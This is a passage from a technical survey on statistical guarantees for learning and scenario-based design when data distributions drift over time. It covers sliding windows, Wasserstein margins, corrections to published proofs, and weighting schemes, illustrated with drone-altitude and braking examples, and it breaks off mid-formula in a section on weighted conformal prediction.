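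With some kinds of imperfect labels, the error still follows a square root rather than a cube root. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study labels that come from a true rule but are sometimes flipped, with a probability that may differ between conditions but stays below one half. The best achievable excess error is again about √(dΔ), if the flip probability is not too close to one half. When another rule disagrees with the true rule about a wind, the label is more likely to match the true rule, so a rule that is nearly as accurate must agree with the true one almost everywhere. In the harder setting, two rules can disagree about many winds and still have almost the same error rate.

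But getting the error to grow only with the square root of Δ may take too much computation. Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm for rules with a flat boundary, but its error grows with Δ^(1/3), and they give evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on this exponent. Their evidence uses an example where all the correct labels are the same until the last stretch of samples, when the boundary starts to move in a random direction. A longer history does not help here, as with the network that used to be perfect.

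Computation also affects the choice of window. If a perfect rule exists at each moment, the window can be short enough that a single rule probably fits every label in it, which makes the rule easy to find. The best such window is about 1/√Δ samples long. Ma and colleagues used a longer one, of about 1/√(γΔ), where γ is the smallest gap between any sample and the boundary. With γ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.000001, that is about 3,200 samples instead of 1,000. Some labels in the longer window contradict each other, but the benefit of the extra samples outweighs this and improves the error bound by a factor of √γ.

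### Counting only the drift that affects the candidates

Total variation distance counts changes that don't affect the average loss of any candidate rule. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaces it with the discrepancy, the largest change in the average loss of any candidate. For a single fixed controller, with a loss of 1 for each violation, the discrepancy is the change in V.

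In one example, samples are spread evenly over a tall rectangle, which then moves vertically. The candidates depend only on horizontal position, whose distribution does not change, so the discrepancy is zero. If one fifth of the rectangle still overlaps its old position, the total variation distance is 0.8.

Their bound applies when the discrepancy between consecutive distributions is at most Δ. A rule chosen from the last N samples is then worse than the best candidate by at most the sum of a term for the richness of the candidates, a term for chance, and (N+1)Δ for drift. The drift term is twice the one for a fixed controller because drift can make the chosen rule look better than it now is and also make the best one look worse. Choosing N in proportion to (d/Δ²)^(1/3) again gives an excess loss of order (dΔ)^(1/3), but Δ may be far smaller here.

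The discrepancy can also be easier to measure than total variation distance. If some candidate is the correct rule, the operator can bound the discrepancy using wind records alone, without knowing which flights would have failed. With n records from each period, the error of the estimate is of order 1/√n, so the operator cannot detect drift much smaller than that. For example, records from 1,000 flights a day are too few to confirm a daily change of 0.1%.

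### Emergency braking with changing brakes

The older theorems show that a good rule exists but not how to compute it, so engineers can rarely get a usable rule from them. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) gives a method for computing one and applies it to a car that must decide by itself when to brake.

As in Helmbold and Long's work, the rule moves and the conditions keep their distribution. Let μ be the average, over the N past samples, of the probability that the rule in force at the time disagrees with the next one, and suppose that μ is at most μ̄. Vertovec and colleagues prove that the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the past samples will mislabel the next one with probability at most

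4μ̄ + ε,

with confidence 1 − β, if N is large enough. Here ε is a further allowance for sampling error, chosen by the engineer.

The factor of 4 comes from two doublings. First, the past labels may by chance disagree with the next rule more often than the average μ, and the proof allows for twice as often. Second, the chosen candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the past labels, so it makes no more than the next rule would have made. The candidate and the next rule may therefore each disagree with the past labels at a rate of up to 2μ̄, possibly on different samples, so they disagree with each other at a rate of at most 4μ̄ on the samples.

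μ is an average over the window, and under steady drift it grows as the window lengthens. Its bound μ̄ is then about Δ(N+1)/2, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the 4μ̄ term. The theorem holds for any number of samples above its minimum, but only if μ̄ is still a valid bound for all of them.

A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, finds the candidate that mislabels the fewest samples. Each candidate is a region with flat sides, and samples inside it are labelled safe. For each sample, a 0–1 variable records whether the label is wrong. To be labelled correctly, a sample that is actually safe must lie on the inner side of every face, while an unsafe one only has to lie beyond at least one face, and further 0–1 variables select which.

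In the braking study, a sample consists of the distance to an obstacle and the square of the car's speed. A sample is safe if the car can stop in time, which depends on the car's mass and braking force. The brakes wear slowly and the mass varies with passengers, fuel and cargo, so the boundary between safe and unsafe samples moves. Because this boundary is one straight line, whose angle is fixed when the rule is computed, d is 1.

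Vertovec and colleagues set β at 0.000001 and ε at 1%, and assumed μ was between 0.78% and 2%. The theorem then required 119,237 samples and guaranteed an error rate of at most 9%. They could discard 95% of the samples before solving because these were too far from the boundary to affect it. The solver took 561 seconds, and the resulting line mislabelled 1,335 of the samples.

They then simulated 500 possible next states of the car and tested the line on 5,000 new samples for each. On average, the line mislabelled about 2.4% of the samples, roughly a quarter of the guaranteed limit. All 500 runs tested the same line, so they show how its error varies with the next state, not how often an unlucky set of training samples would produce a bad line. The error rate also combines unnecessary braking with failure to brake when necessary, and a safety certificate would have to limit failure to brake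 separately.

The assumption that μ is at least 0.78% is strange because it requires the rule to move by a minimum amount. Vertovec and colleagues introduced it to repair what they identify as a gap in Helmbold and Long's proof. They need to rule out the event that the past labels disagree with the next rule more than 2μ of the time. When μ is tiny, μ and 2μ are close together, so this takes very many samples. With a minimum of 0.1% instead of 0.78%, the theorem would require about 7.3 million samples.

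A small change to the proof, defining the bad event as disagreement more than 2μ̄ of the time, removes this requirement. Since μ is at most μ̄, the observed disagreement must exceed its average by at least μ̄ for the bad event to occur. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−2Nμ̄²), however small μ is. The rest of the proof uses only the limit of 2μ̄, so it still works. With μ̄ = 2%, ruling out the bad event takes 18,136 samples and the other part of the theorem takes 118,739, so the theorem requires the larger number. The change would have saved the braking study only 498 samples, but the theorem would also cover brakes that hardly wear at all.

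The same inequality can also improve the guarantee. With 119,237 samples, the observed disagreement is very unlikely to exceed its average by more than 0.78 percentage points, so the proof can use 2.78% instead of doubling 2% to 4%. In a worked calculation, this change lowers the guaranteed error rate from 9% to 6.6% without new data.

The theorem would apply to the drones if their rotors wore out in an unchanging climate, but it does not cover a change of season. Vertovec and colleagues leave drifting conditions to future work. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) treats both kinds of drift together for prediction errors and gives an algorithm whose long-run error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

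## How is a scenario guarantee proved when each scenario has a different distribution?

The operator faces drifting winds when she uses recorded flights to set an altitude band. The braking theorem does not cover drifting winds. Campi and Garatti's proof does not cover them either, because it treats the flights as interchangeable.

In *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022) proved a guarantee for designs chosen from drifting data. They assume that the scenarios are independent, that each may have its own distribution, and that the engineer knows a limit ρ(k) on the Wasserstein distance the distribution can move in k steps. Steady drift gives ρ(k) = ωk, but the limit can also allow for rare large jumps. Scenario i of N comes N+1−i steps before the next, unseen scenario, so their distributions are at most ρ(N+1−i)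 apart.

### The margin lemma

A small Wasserstein distance did not limit V for drones that flew exactly at the three-metre limit. Yan and colleagues solve this problem by making each sampled constraint stricter. They place a ball of radius r_i around scenario i, containing every condition within that distance of the recorded one, and require the design to be safe throughout the ball. If the recorded wind was 8 m/s and the radius is 1 m/s, the drone must cope with every wind from 7 to 9 m/s.

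For any fixed design, they prove that

P(safe throughout the ball around scenario i) ≤ P(safe in the next scenario) + ρ(N+1−i)/r_i.

The proof pairs the past scenario with an imaginary twin that has the same distribution as the next scenario. It uses the pairing with the smallest average distance between the two. That average is the Wasserstein distance, so it is at most ρ(N+1−i). Suppose the design is safe throughout the ball. Then it can be unsafe for the twin only if the twin lies outside the ball, more than r_i away. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the twin lies that far away is at most the average distance divided by r_i, and so at most ρ(N+1−i)/r_i.

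The lemma gives the operator the bound she needed for her half-metre margin. Suppose she knows the probability that the drone strays more than 2.5 metres from its path, and the distribution of deviations then moves by a Wasserstein distance of one millimetre. The new probability of straying more than three metres is at most the old probability of straying more than 2.5 metres plus 0.001/0.5, or 0.2 percentage points. With a margin of one centimetre, the addition would be 10 percentage points, and with no margin there is no bound.

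### From one design to many

Yan and colleagues use the lemma in a sample average approximation, which accepts any design that violates at most a fraction α of the sampled constraints. Setting α to zero gives the constraints of an ordinary scenario program.

Suppose first that there are only M candidate designs, and consider a bad one, which would violate the requirement in the next period with probability above ε. By the lemma, this design fails somewhere in the ball around scenario i with probability at least

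p_i = ε − ρ(N+1−i)/r_i,

or zero if this is negative. The method accepts the bad design only if it fails on at most αN of the scenarios. The number of failures behaves like the number of heads from N coins with different biases, which has a Poisson binomial distribution. If Ψ is the probability of at most αN heads when coin i has bias p_i, then the probability that the method accepts any bad design is at most MΨ. When α is zero, Ψ is simply the product of all the factors 1 − p_i.

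This guarantee covers every accepted design at once, so the engineer may pick any of them, including one that a solver found before it finished. Covering them all introduces the factor M. The required number of scenarios grows only logarithmically with M, but M is infinite for a design such as the altitude band, whose floor and ceiling can take any value.

For infinite sets of designs, Yan and colleagues assume that no two designs differ by more than D in any variable and that the constraint function changes by at most L per unit of change in the design (a Lipschitz condition). They also require the sampled constraints to hold with a margin γ. The proof selects some of the bad designs so that every bad design lies within γ/L of a selected one. If a bad design satisfies a sampled constraint with margin γ, the selected design near it satisfies the same constraint without the margin, so the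 proof only has to count the selected designs. With n design variables, there are at most (LD/γ + 1)^n of them, and this number replaces M.

Suppose the floor and the ceiling can each vary over ten metres and the spare margin is five centimetres. Then n = 2, L = 1 and the net has at most 201², or 40,401, points. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.0001, no allowed violations and a drift loss of 0.02 per scenario, 238 flights are enough for the guarantee.

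In an example with ten variables and LD/γ = 1, Yan and colleagues show that their net gives a bound many orders of magnitude better than an earlier one. That ratio is unrealistic because, when γ is as large as LD, a design can pass a sampled constraint only if every other design in the set satisfies it. Their bound is still better than the earlier one at smaller margins, but the net is then much larger.

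### Margins that grow with age

The engineer can choose a different radius for each scenario. Yan and colleagues suggest making it proportional to the possible drift,

r_i = ρ(N+1−i)/θ,

so that every scenario loses the same amount θ from its tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality then gives their Corollary 1. With confidence 1 − β, every accepted design has a violation probability of at most ε in the next period if

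N ≥ ln(M/β) / (2(ε − α − θ)²).

With 1,000 candidate designs, ε = 0.1, β = 0.0001 and α = θ = 0.02, this requires 2,239 scenarios, compared with 1,260 if there were no drift. If no violations are allowed, the exact product can replace Hoeffding's inequality, which reduces the requirement to 194 scenarios with drift (θ = 0.02) and 153 without.

The drift rate determines the radii but does not appear in the formula for N. For the drones, ω is about 0.00001 m/s per flight, so the newest flight gets a radius of 0.0005 m/s and the oldest of 2,239 flights gets 1.12 m/s. Doubling the number of flights would double the largest radius. A longer record therefore makes the design more cautious, whereas in the clean-record bound it raised the certified level.

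If the balls contain only conditions that can occur, a design that is safe under every possible condition always remains acceptable. Yan and colleagues also expect the optimiser to use its allowed violations mostly on old scenarios, because these have the largest balls and ignoring them leaves the most freedom in choosing a design.

Proportional radii are convenient, but they don't give the best bound. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the average loss, and under steady drift, equal radii give the same average loss as proportional radii with the same mean. In a worked calculation, radii that grow with the square root of age reduce the average loss by about 11% for the same mean radius. Whether this gives a better design depends on which scenarios restrict it.

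### Extending the proof to scenario programs

*Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) combines the balls with the scenario approach. Every sampled constraint must hold throughout its ball. The guarantee covers only the optimal solution. In a convex program, at most d scenarios determine that solution, so a finite set or a net is unnecessary. In the paper's simpler model, any two of the distributions are within Wasserstein distance ρ of each other, and all the balls can have the same radius r.

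The proof counts the sets of scenarios that could determine the solution. Choose any d of the N scenarios and solve the program with those alone. Suppose the resulting design is bad, with a violation probability above ε in the next period. It can be the solution of the full program only if it is safe throughout the balls around the other N − d scenarios. By the margin lemma, each of these has a probability of at most 1 − ε + ρ/r, and since the scenarios are independent, the probabilities multiply. There are C(N,d) ways to choose the d scenarios, so

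P(V > ε) ≤ C(N,d) (1 − ε + ρ/r)^(N−d),

provided that ρ/r is smaller than ε.

For the altitude band, with d = 2, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, this requires 182 flights without drift and 236 if ρ/r is 0.02. The classical bound required only 113 flights without drift, because its proof includes a calculation of how often a supporting pair gives a bad band. That calculation requires every pair to be equally likely to set the band, which is no longer true when the winds drift. The counting proof omits the calculation and treats every pair as though it always gave a bad band, which raises the requirement from 113 to 182 flights even without drift.

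The same counting works for drift in total variation, without any balls, because a flight k places back has a violation probability of at least V − kΔ. With Δ = 0.000001, the distribution drifts so little over the window of 182 flights that 182 are still enough. Drift matters more at strict tolerances, which need longer windows.

In a non-convex program, d does not limit how many scenarios determine the solution. Shukla and colleagues therefore count them after solving. If k scenarios alone give the same solution as all N, then with confidence 1 − β,

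V ≤ 1 + ρ/r − (β / (N C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)).

The formula comes from dividing β equally among the N values of k from 0 to N − 1. For N = 1,000, β = 0.0001 and k = 5, it gives 4.5% without drift and 6.5% with a loss of 0.02. Shukla and colleagues apply it to a controller that has eight steps to bring an uncertain system close to a target, using only whole-number inputs from −5 to 5.

### Corrections to the published proof

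The convex theorem in Shukla and colleagues' paper needs some repair. It ends with an exponential form of the bound,

C(N,d) exp(ρ(N+1−d)/r − ε).

In the printed bound, the number of scenarios multiplies the drift loss but not the tolerance ε. The correct form is C(N,d) exp(−(N−d)(ε − ρ/r)). The printed bound is larger than this, so it is valid, but it is useless as a bound on a probability. For N = 309, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 43,000 even with no drift. The step before the printed bound also has an exponent of N+1−d, although only N−d scenarios remain after choosing d. This error is minor and would give 234 flights instead of 236 for the altitude band.

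More seriously, the paper's version of the margin lemma omits the requirement that the design be safe throughout the ball. The lemma compares the probability that a design is safe for a past scenario with the probability that it is safe for the next one, and it is false without that requirement. For the drones exactly at the three-metre limit, a shift of one millimetre changes the probability of safety from 1 to 0, yet the lemma bounds the difference by 0.001/r. The printed proof multiplies the probability that the design is safe by the probability that the twin is close, as though the two events were independent. The theorem still holds because the program being solved enforces the constraint throughout each ball, so Yan and colleagues' lemma can replace the faulty one.

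### What the margin costs

Shukla and colleagues tested the convex bound on a point-covering problem, which asks for the shortest interval that will contain the next random number with probability at least 90%. It has the same form as the altitude band. They used 309 scenarios and compared the ordinary scenario solution with robust solutions for four radii:

| Radius r | Half-width of the interval | Confidence parameter β |
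|---|---|---|
| None (drift ignored) | 3.25 | 0.0001 |
| 1.8 | 5.05 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 5.25 | 0.042 |
| 2.2 | 5.45 | 0.011 |
| 2.4 | 5.65 | 0.0028 |

The half-width grows by exactly r, since the interval must contain the whole ball around each number. Even at r = 2.4, where the interval is 74% wider than the ordinary one, β is 28 times larger. The real loss of confidence is greater, because the counting bound for 309 scenarios without drift gives a β of about 4 × 10^−10, far below the 0.0001 in the first row.

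The paper does not give the value of ρ for this test, but the β values imply roughly 0.11. Restoring β to 0.0001 with the same 309 scenarios would then require a radius of about 3 and a half-width of more than 6. At r = 1.8, about 520 scenarios would be enough instead. Adding scenarios works only because the model limits the distance between any two distributions to ρ, however far apart in time they are. Under steady drift, the extra scenarios would be older and would need larger balls.

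The table gives calculated guarantees, and Shukla and colleagues did not count how often new, drifted numbers fell outside the intervals. The table therefore shows how much margin the method adds, but not how much of that margin was necessary.

A radius of 1.8 is about 16 times the assumed limit on the average movement. Markov's inequality requires such a large radius because it must hold even in the worst case, where most scenarios stay where they are and about 6% move by just over 1.8. If the drift moved every scenario by at most 0.11, a radius of 0.11 would be enough, with no loss.

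An engineer who can limit the root-mean-square movement, not just the average, can use a bound between these extremes. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance gives a loss of (ρ/r)². With ρ = 0.11 and r = 1.8, the loss falls from 0.06 to 0.004, and β for the 309 scenarios falls from 0.17 to below 10^−8. Seasonal drift that strengthens most winds slightly may well satisfy such a limit, but the operator would need data to show that it does.

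### Paying for drift with confidence instead

The proofs so far account for drift in the tolerance ε. Pairing all the samples with twins accounts for it in the confidence parameter β instead. Suppose each recorded flight has a twin from the next-period distribution, matched as in the ageing bound, so that the two winds differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between their distributions. If none of the N pairs differ, the record is exactly what the operator would have collected under the next-period distribution, and any theorem for identically distributed scenarios applies to it.

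The extra chance of error is the probability that at least one pair differs. For independent samples at distances d_1 to d_N, this is at most 1 − (1−d_1)…(1−d_N), which is never more than the sum of the distances. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) derives this product for independent yes-or-no outcomes, and *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling* (2024) uses the same step for averages over samples that each come from a distribution slightly different from the intended one.

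This method keeps the classical bound for the altitude band. The operator needs only 113 flights, but with Δ = 0.000001 the distances add up to 0.0064, so β rises from 0.0001 to 0.0065. To keep the total at 0.0001, she could allow half for sampling error and half for drift, but she would then need 120 flights and a drift rate about 145 times slower. The counting proof needs 182 flights and keeps β at 0.0001 at the actual drift rate.

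A comparison for longer windows shows how quickly the cost in confidence grows:

| Flights in the window | Average distance, if ε pays | Added to β, if β pays |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.006 percentage points | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 0.39 |
| 5,257 | 0.26 percentage points | 0.999999 |

If we account for the drift by increasing ε, each old flight only has to be a slightly weaker test of the design, so the increase depends on the average distance. If we increase β instead, the distances add up, because a single differing pair voids the whole certificate. The increase in β becomes prohibitively large when N reaches about √(2/Δ), or about 1,400 flights here.

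Wasserstein balls make the problem worse. If each of 236 twins has a 2% chance of lying outside its ball, the guaranteed probability that all of them lie inside is less than 1%. The twins inside their balls also differ from the recorded scenarios, so the program might have a different solution for them, and a theorem about the optimal solution does not carry over directly.

Accounting for drift through β is therefore best suited to short windows or very slow drift. Its main advantage is that it needs no new proof. It works for non-convex programs, bounds based on the number of support constraints, and any other result that assumes independent, identically distributed data.

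### Newer bounds for a single shift

The main advance since then deals with a single change in distribution between design and deployment. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) studied designs that must withstand altered versions of their data. They then used the results to bound the risk when all the training scenarios come from one distribution and the deployment distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance μ of it.

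After solving the program, the engineer places a ball of radius R around each scenario and counts the scenarios whose ball contains a violation, together with those that touch or break a constraint in the program itself. Let s be this count. A formula converts s into an upper limit ε̄(s) on the probability that the ball around a new scenario contains a violation. The violation probability after the shift is then at most

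ε̄(s) + μ/R,

with confidence 1 − β. The second term is the same loss as in the margin lemma. The improvement lies in the first term, which depends on the data and not on the number of design variables. The design also need not include the balls, although a design that ignores them will usually have a larger count.

In an example based on flight data, Campi and colleagues show how much it can help to include altered versions of the data in the design. They trained two prediction bands and calculated an upper limit on the risk that some altered version of a new data point would fall outside each band. For the ordinary band, 108 data points counted towards s and the limit was 12.0%. The band trained to contain altered points as well was 18% wider, but only 14 data points counted towards s and the limit was 2.9%.

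Increasing R lowers μ/R, but it also makes more balls touch the unsafe region, which raises the count. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* therefore tries 30 radii and keeps the one with the smallest total bound. Because the choice depends on the same data, each radius gets only one thirtieth of β. The paper then tests the charging schedules on 40 shifted distributions. The robust schedule's average violation rate stayed below its certified limit, but with 2,000 training scenarios, an ordinary schedule exceeded the robust schedule's limit.

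In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the bound to the region that a moving system may reach over 25 time steps. They used 1,000 sampled trajectories per experiment, and their test distributions had slightly different averages and about 5% more spread. The observed violation rates stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried. They warn that the term μ/R can become large under a bigger shift unless the engineer changes R.

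These newer bounds suit a controller designed in a simulator and then used in the real world, or a batch of data collected quickly before a slow change. They do not cover scenarios that drifted while the engineer was collecting them. If she collects them over a short enough window, she could account for that drift with β and for the later shift with μ/R.

Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) lets the distribution depend on the decision, but draws identically distributed scenarios for each decision. *Don't Look Back in Anger* covers drifting samples, but gives older ones less weight instead of a larger ball. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, by Berger and Jungers (2025), uses earlier solutions to estimate how many scenarios a recurring problem needs. They simulate a time-varying distribution, but their proof assumes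 that the problem stays the same, and they leave the theory of slow change to future work.

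## Should old scenarios be dropped or down-weighted?

The best window for the drone operator's clean record held 5,257 flights. She gave the oldest of them full weight and the flight before it no weight, although the winds on the two were almost equally out of date. She could instead reduce each flight's weight gradually with age. Only some kinds of scenario program allow this, and under steady drift it improves little on a well-chosen window.

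### Where a weight can enter

An ordinary scenario program, such as the one in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), minimises a cost J(x) over designs x while requiring g(x, ξ_i) ≤ 0 for every recorded scenario ξ_i. Here g is positive if the design violates the safety requirement. Multiplying one of these constraints by a weight of 0.01 changes nothing, because 0.01 × g is at most zero exactly when g is. A flight from last year therefore restricts the altitude band as much as one from this morning, unless the operator removes it. The sliding-window program does so:

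minimise J(x) subject to g(x, ξ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where ξ_1 is the newest scenario and ξ_N the oldest one in the window.

Weights have an effect only if the program may violate some of the sampled constraints. The sample average program of Yan and colleagues allows this, but it counts every violation equally. A discounted program uses a weighted count:

minimise J(x) subject to Σ w_i 1[g(x, ξ_i) > 0] ≤ α,

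where 1[…] equals 1 for a violated constraint and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to one. The usual choice, which *Time-Varying Optimization for Streaming Data Via Temporal Weighting* (2025) writes out for a related problem, multiplies the weight by a discount factor γ for each step back in time. With T recorded flights, w_i = (1−γ)γ^(i−1)/(1−γ^T). *Weighted-Scenario Optimisation for the Chance Constrained Travelling Thief Problem* (2025) also writes a chance constraint over weighted scenarios, but its scenarios are alternative versions of a packing problem, not records of different ages.

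Suppose γ is 0.99, α is 2% and the record is long. Flights more than 390 places back then have a combined weight of just under 2%, so the design may violate all of them. The discounted program is therefore never more restrictive than a strict window of 390 flights. But the design may instead violate the two newest flights, which together weigh 1.99%. The operator would have to forbid this separately if she wanted the design to cope with the latest weather.

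Discounting also makes the program harder to solve because it requires a 0–1 variable for each flight, as in the braking study. The program is then no longer convex, so the limit of d support constraints does not apply.

### Effective sample size and average drift

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, revised November 2026) gives the fullest treatment of weights under drift. It uses a reference distribution that gives probability w_i to recorded scenario i. The engineer then chooses the design with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance R of this reference. The resulting guarantee holds if the next-period distribution is also within R of the reference. A larger R makes this more likely but also makes the design more conservative.

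Two numbers determine how good a set of weights is. The effective sample size is

N_eff = 1/Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals N for N equal weights, and 1 if a single flight has all the weight. For exponential weights it approaches (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 199 for γ = 0.99. As *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out, keeping more old data does not raise this limit, so statistical error cannot vanish unless γ moves towards 1.

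The other number is the weighted cumulative drift D, the weighted average distance that the distribution may have moved since each flight. Under steady drift, D = ω Σ w_i i, which is the drift rate times the weighted average age of the flights.

For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, whose order is 1, Keehan and colleagues prove that the next-period distribution lies outside the radius with probability at most

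exp(−c N_eff (R − D)²),

if R exceeds D by a large enough margin. The constant c depends on the size of the range of possible conditions.

The proof first considers a fixed distribution and writes the weighted record as a mixture of equally weighted records. For example, if three flights have weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, half of the mixture is the equally weighted record of all three, a third is the equally weighted record of the newest two, and a sixth is the newest flight alone. Known results cover each part, and adding them up gives an average error of order N_eff^(−q), where q depends on how many numbers describe a scenario.

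They then pair each past flight with a twin from the next-period distribution, as in Yan and colleagues' margin lemma. This adds at most D to the average error. Replacing one flight with another can change the distance only in proportion to that flight's weight, so McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far such a quantity deviates from its average, gives the exponential bound. This last step requires the possible conditions to lie in a bounded range.

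The average error shrinks slowly when each scenario consists of many numbers. For a wind record with ten numbers, q is 0.1, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the effective sample size. Keehan and colleagues list this dependence on dimension as an open problem, along with extending the theory to samples that depend on one another.

### The best weights

Since c does not depend on the weights, the best ones maximise N_eff (R − D)². Shifting a little weight onto a flight raises Σ w_i² in proportion to the weight the flight already has, and raises D in proportion to its age. At the optimum, no shift between two flights can help, so a flight's weight plus a constant times its age must be the same for all flights in use. The best weights therefore fall in a straight line:

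w_i is proportional to R/ω − i, and is zero once i reaches R/ω.

The two traditional schemes each have one number to tune. For the same steady drift and order 1, the best window contains about (2R/ω − 1)/3 flights, rounded up or down. With a very long record, the best smoothing rate 1 − γ (the weight of the newest flight) is the smaller of 1 and 3/(R/ω + 1).

A worked calculation for R/ω = 10 compares them:

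| Weights | N_eff | Average age | N_eff × (10 − average age)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 6 flights | 6 | 3.5 | 253.5 |
| Exponential, smoothing rate 3/11 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 254.0 |
| Triangular, over 9 flights | 7.11 | 3.67 | 285.0 |

The exponential and triangular weights give the flights the same average age here, but the triangular weights have a larger effective sample size because they are spread more evenly over the recent flights. The exponential weights put 27% on the newest flight and still leave some weight on very old ones.

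For both windows and exponential weights, the average age is (N_eff + 1)/2, so neither has a real advantage under steady drift. Exponential weights do slightly better only because a window must contain a whole number of flights. If the triangular weights achieved β = 0.000001, the window would achieve about 0.0000046 with the same radius, or it could keep β at 0.000001 with a radius about 4% larger.

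Keehan and colleagues show that triangular weights also work well when they are not exactly optimal. Their model lets the distribution move by up to ωi^η in i steps. Steady drift has η = 1, while a mean that follows a random walk typically moves like the square root of time, so η = 1/2. The best weight for a scenario i steps old drops from its maximum by an amount proportional to i^(ηp), until it reaches zero, where p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. A higher p penalises the most outdated flights more, because the Wasserstein distance averages the p-th powers of the distances.

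If 0 < η ≤ 1, p ≥ 1 and ηp is between 1 and 2, the best triangular weights do at least as well as any window or exponential weights, and they achieve at least 125/128, or about 98%, of the best possible exponent in the simplified bound. This holds for any R, ω and record length. The random walk with p = 1 falls outside these conditions, but in numerical tests triangular weights still achieved at least 95% for ηp from 1/4 to 7/2. Exponential weights did best when ηp was much smaller, but did badly when it was much larger because they never discard anything.

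Better weights do not remove the lower limit that drift sets on the radius. For steady drift and order 1, the smallest radius that the theory certifies grows with the cube root of ω over a middle range of drift rates, provided the record reaches back a number of steps proportional to ω^(−2/3). The margin for tests with failures depended on Δ in the same way. When drift is very fast, it is best to give all the weight to the latest observation, and the radius grows in proportion to ω.

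### A test with drifting demand

Keehan and colleagues tested their method on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Each unit of unmet demand cost between 3 and 9, and each leftover unit cost 1. Each of 1,000 simulated customers bought one item or nothing, with probabilities that followed a random walk. The seller had 100 past observations and used the last 30 ordering periods to tune each method. They averaged the results over 3,000 simulations.

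With one item and little drift, giving all observations equal weight was cheapest. The weighted robust method was best under moderate or greater drift, and its advantage was larger with more items. With ten items, it cost about 11% less than exponential smoothing when each purchase probability could move by up to 0.05 per period, and about 15% less when it could move by up to 0.1. Triangular weights did as well as the optimal ones, within the standard error.

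These savings reflect both the new weights and the new method's protection against nearby distributions. The smoothing method only minimised the weighted average cost. In theory, changing from exponential to triangular weights reduces the radius by only about 4%, so much of the saving probably came from the protection. The seller also chose R and ω based on the costs those values had produced in the past, so the experiment shows that the method made good decisions but does not certify the radius.

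### From a distribution to a violation probability

A certificate must bound V, but the theorem of Keehan and colleagues bounds the distance to a distribution. The margin lemma's argument connects the two. If the next-period distribution is within R of the weighted record, then for every design at once,

V ≤ (weighted share of scenarios within distance r of a violation) + R/r.

Suppose a single wind speed between 0 and 20 m/s describes each flight, ω is 0.00001 m/s and β is 0.000001. The constants in the proof can be calculated for one-dimensional scenarios, and triangular weights over about 49,000 flights give R = 0.49 m/s. Even if the drones could cope with winds 5 m/s stronger than any on record, the second term would add almost 10 percentage points to V.

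The same radius is more useful for bounding an average. If one extra metre per second of wind changes the drone's deviation by at most 10 cm, the average deviation on the next flight is within 5 cm of the weighted average of the recorded deviations. This is true for every controller with that sensitivity, including one chosen from the same data.

For V itself, it is better to count violations directly and measure drift in total variation. Hoeffding's inequality also works with unequal weights. For a fixed controller, with confidence 1 − β,

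V ≤ (weighted failure rate) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N_eff)) + Δ Σ w_i i.

The trade-off between effective sample size and average age is the same here, so triangular weights are again the best. With Δ = 0.000001 and β = 0.000001, the best window, 19,045 flights, puts the certified level 2.86 percentage points above the observed failure rate. Triangular weights over 27,467 flights reduce this margin to 2.75 points, while exponential weights leave it at 2.86.

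This inequality also gives a guarantee for the discounted program, and the control literature appears to lack one. Suppose there are M candidate designs and the operator accepts only those whose weighted violation count is at most α. Yan and colleagues' argument for finite sets then applies with ln(M/β) in place of ln(1/β) and α in place of the failure rate. With 1,000 candidates, α = 2%, β = 0.0001 and the same drift, every accepted design has V at most 4.9% with triangular weights and 5.0% with a window.

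If all the tests pass, the operator already has the benefit of triangular weights, because the flight i places back added V − iΔ to the exponent in the clean-record calculation. Its contribution therefore fell linearly with i and reached zero at the end of the best window.

Berger and Jungers come closest to using a discounted scenario program in control, but they weight the records of earlier solutions (their sample sizes and violation probabilities) rather than the constraints. In one simulation, they planned a path around obstacles that swayed from side to side and gave the record from step t a weight of t. The violation probability stayed below the 10% limit in about 90% of the 100 steps, as intended.

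Weights proportional to t are triangular weights that reach back to the first step. Their effective sample size is 75 at step 100 and keeps growing. The average age of the data also grows, so under lasting drift these weights would eventually rely on data that is too old. The swaying obstacles returned to the same positions about every 63 steps, which made old records less harmful than they would be under a steady trend.

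### Weighted conformal prediction

Weights can also determine a limit directly. Conformal prediction takes a score for each past case, such as how far the drone strayed on each flight, and sets a limit that most of the scores fall within. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to drifting data by using a weighted quantile.

Each past flight receives a weight between 0 and 1, and the coming flight receives a weight of 1. After dividing all the weights by their sum, the operator treats the unknown score of the coming flight as infinite. She then chooses the smallest limit for which at most a share ε of the total weight lies above it. If the coming flight were interchangeable with each past one, it would exceed the limit with probability at most ε. For independent flights, Barber and colleagues prove that drift raises this probability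 by at most

2 Σ w̃_i TV(P_i, P_next),

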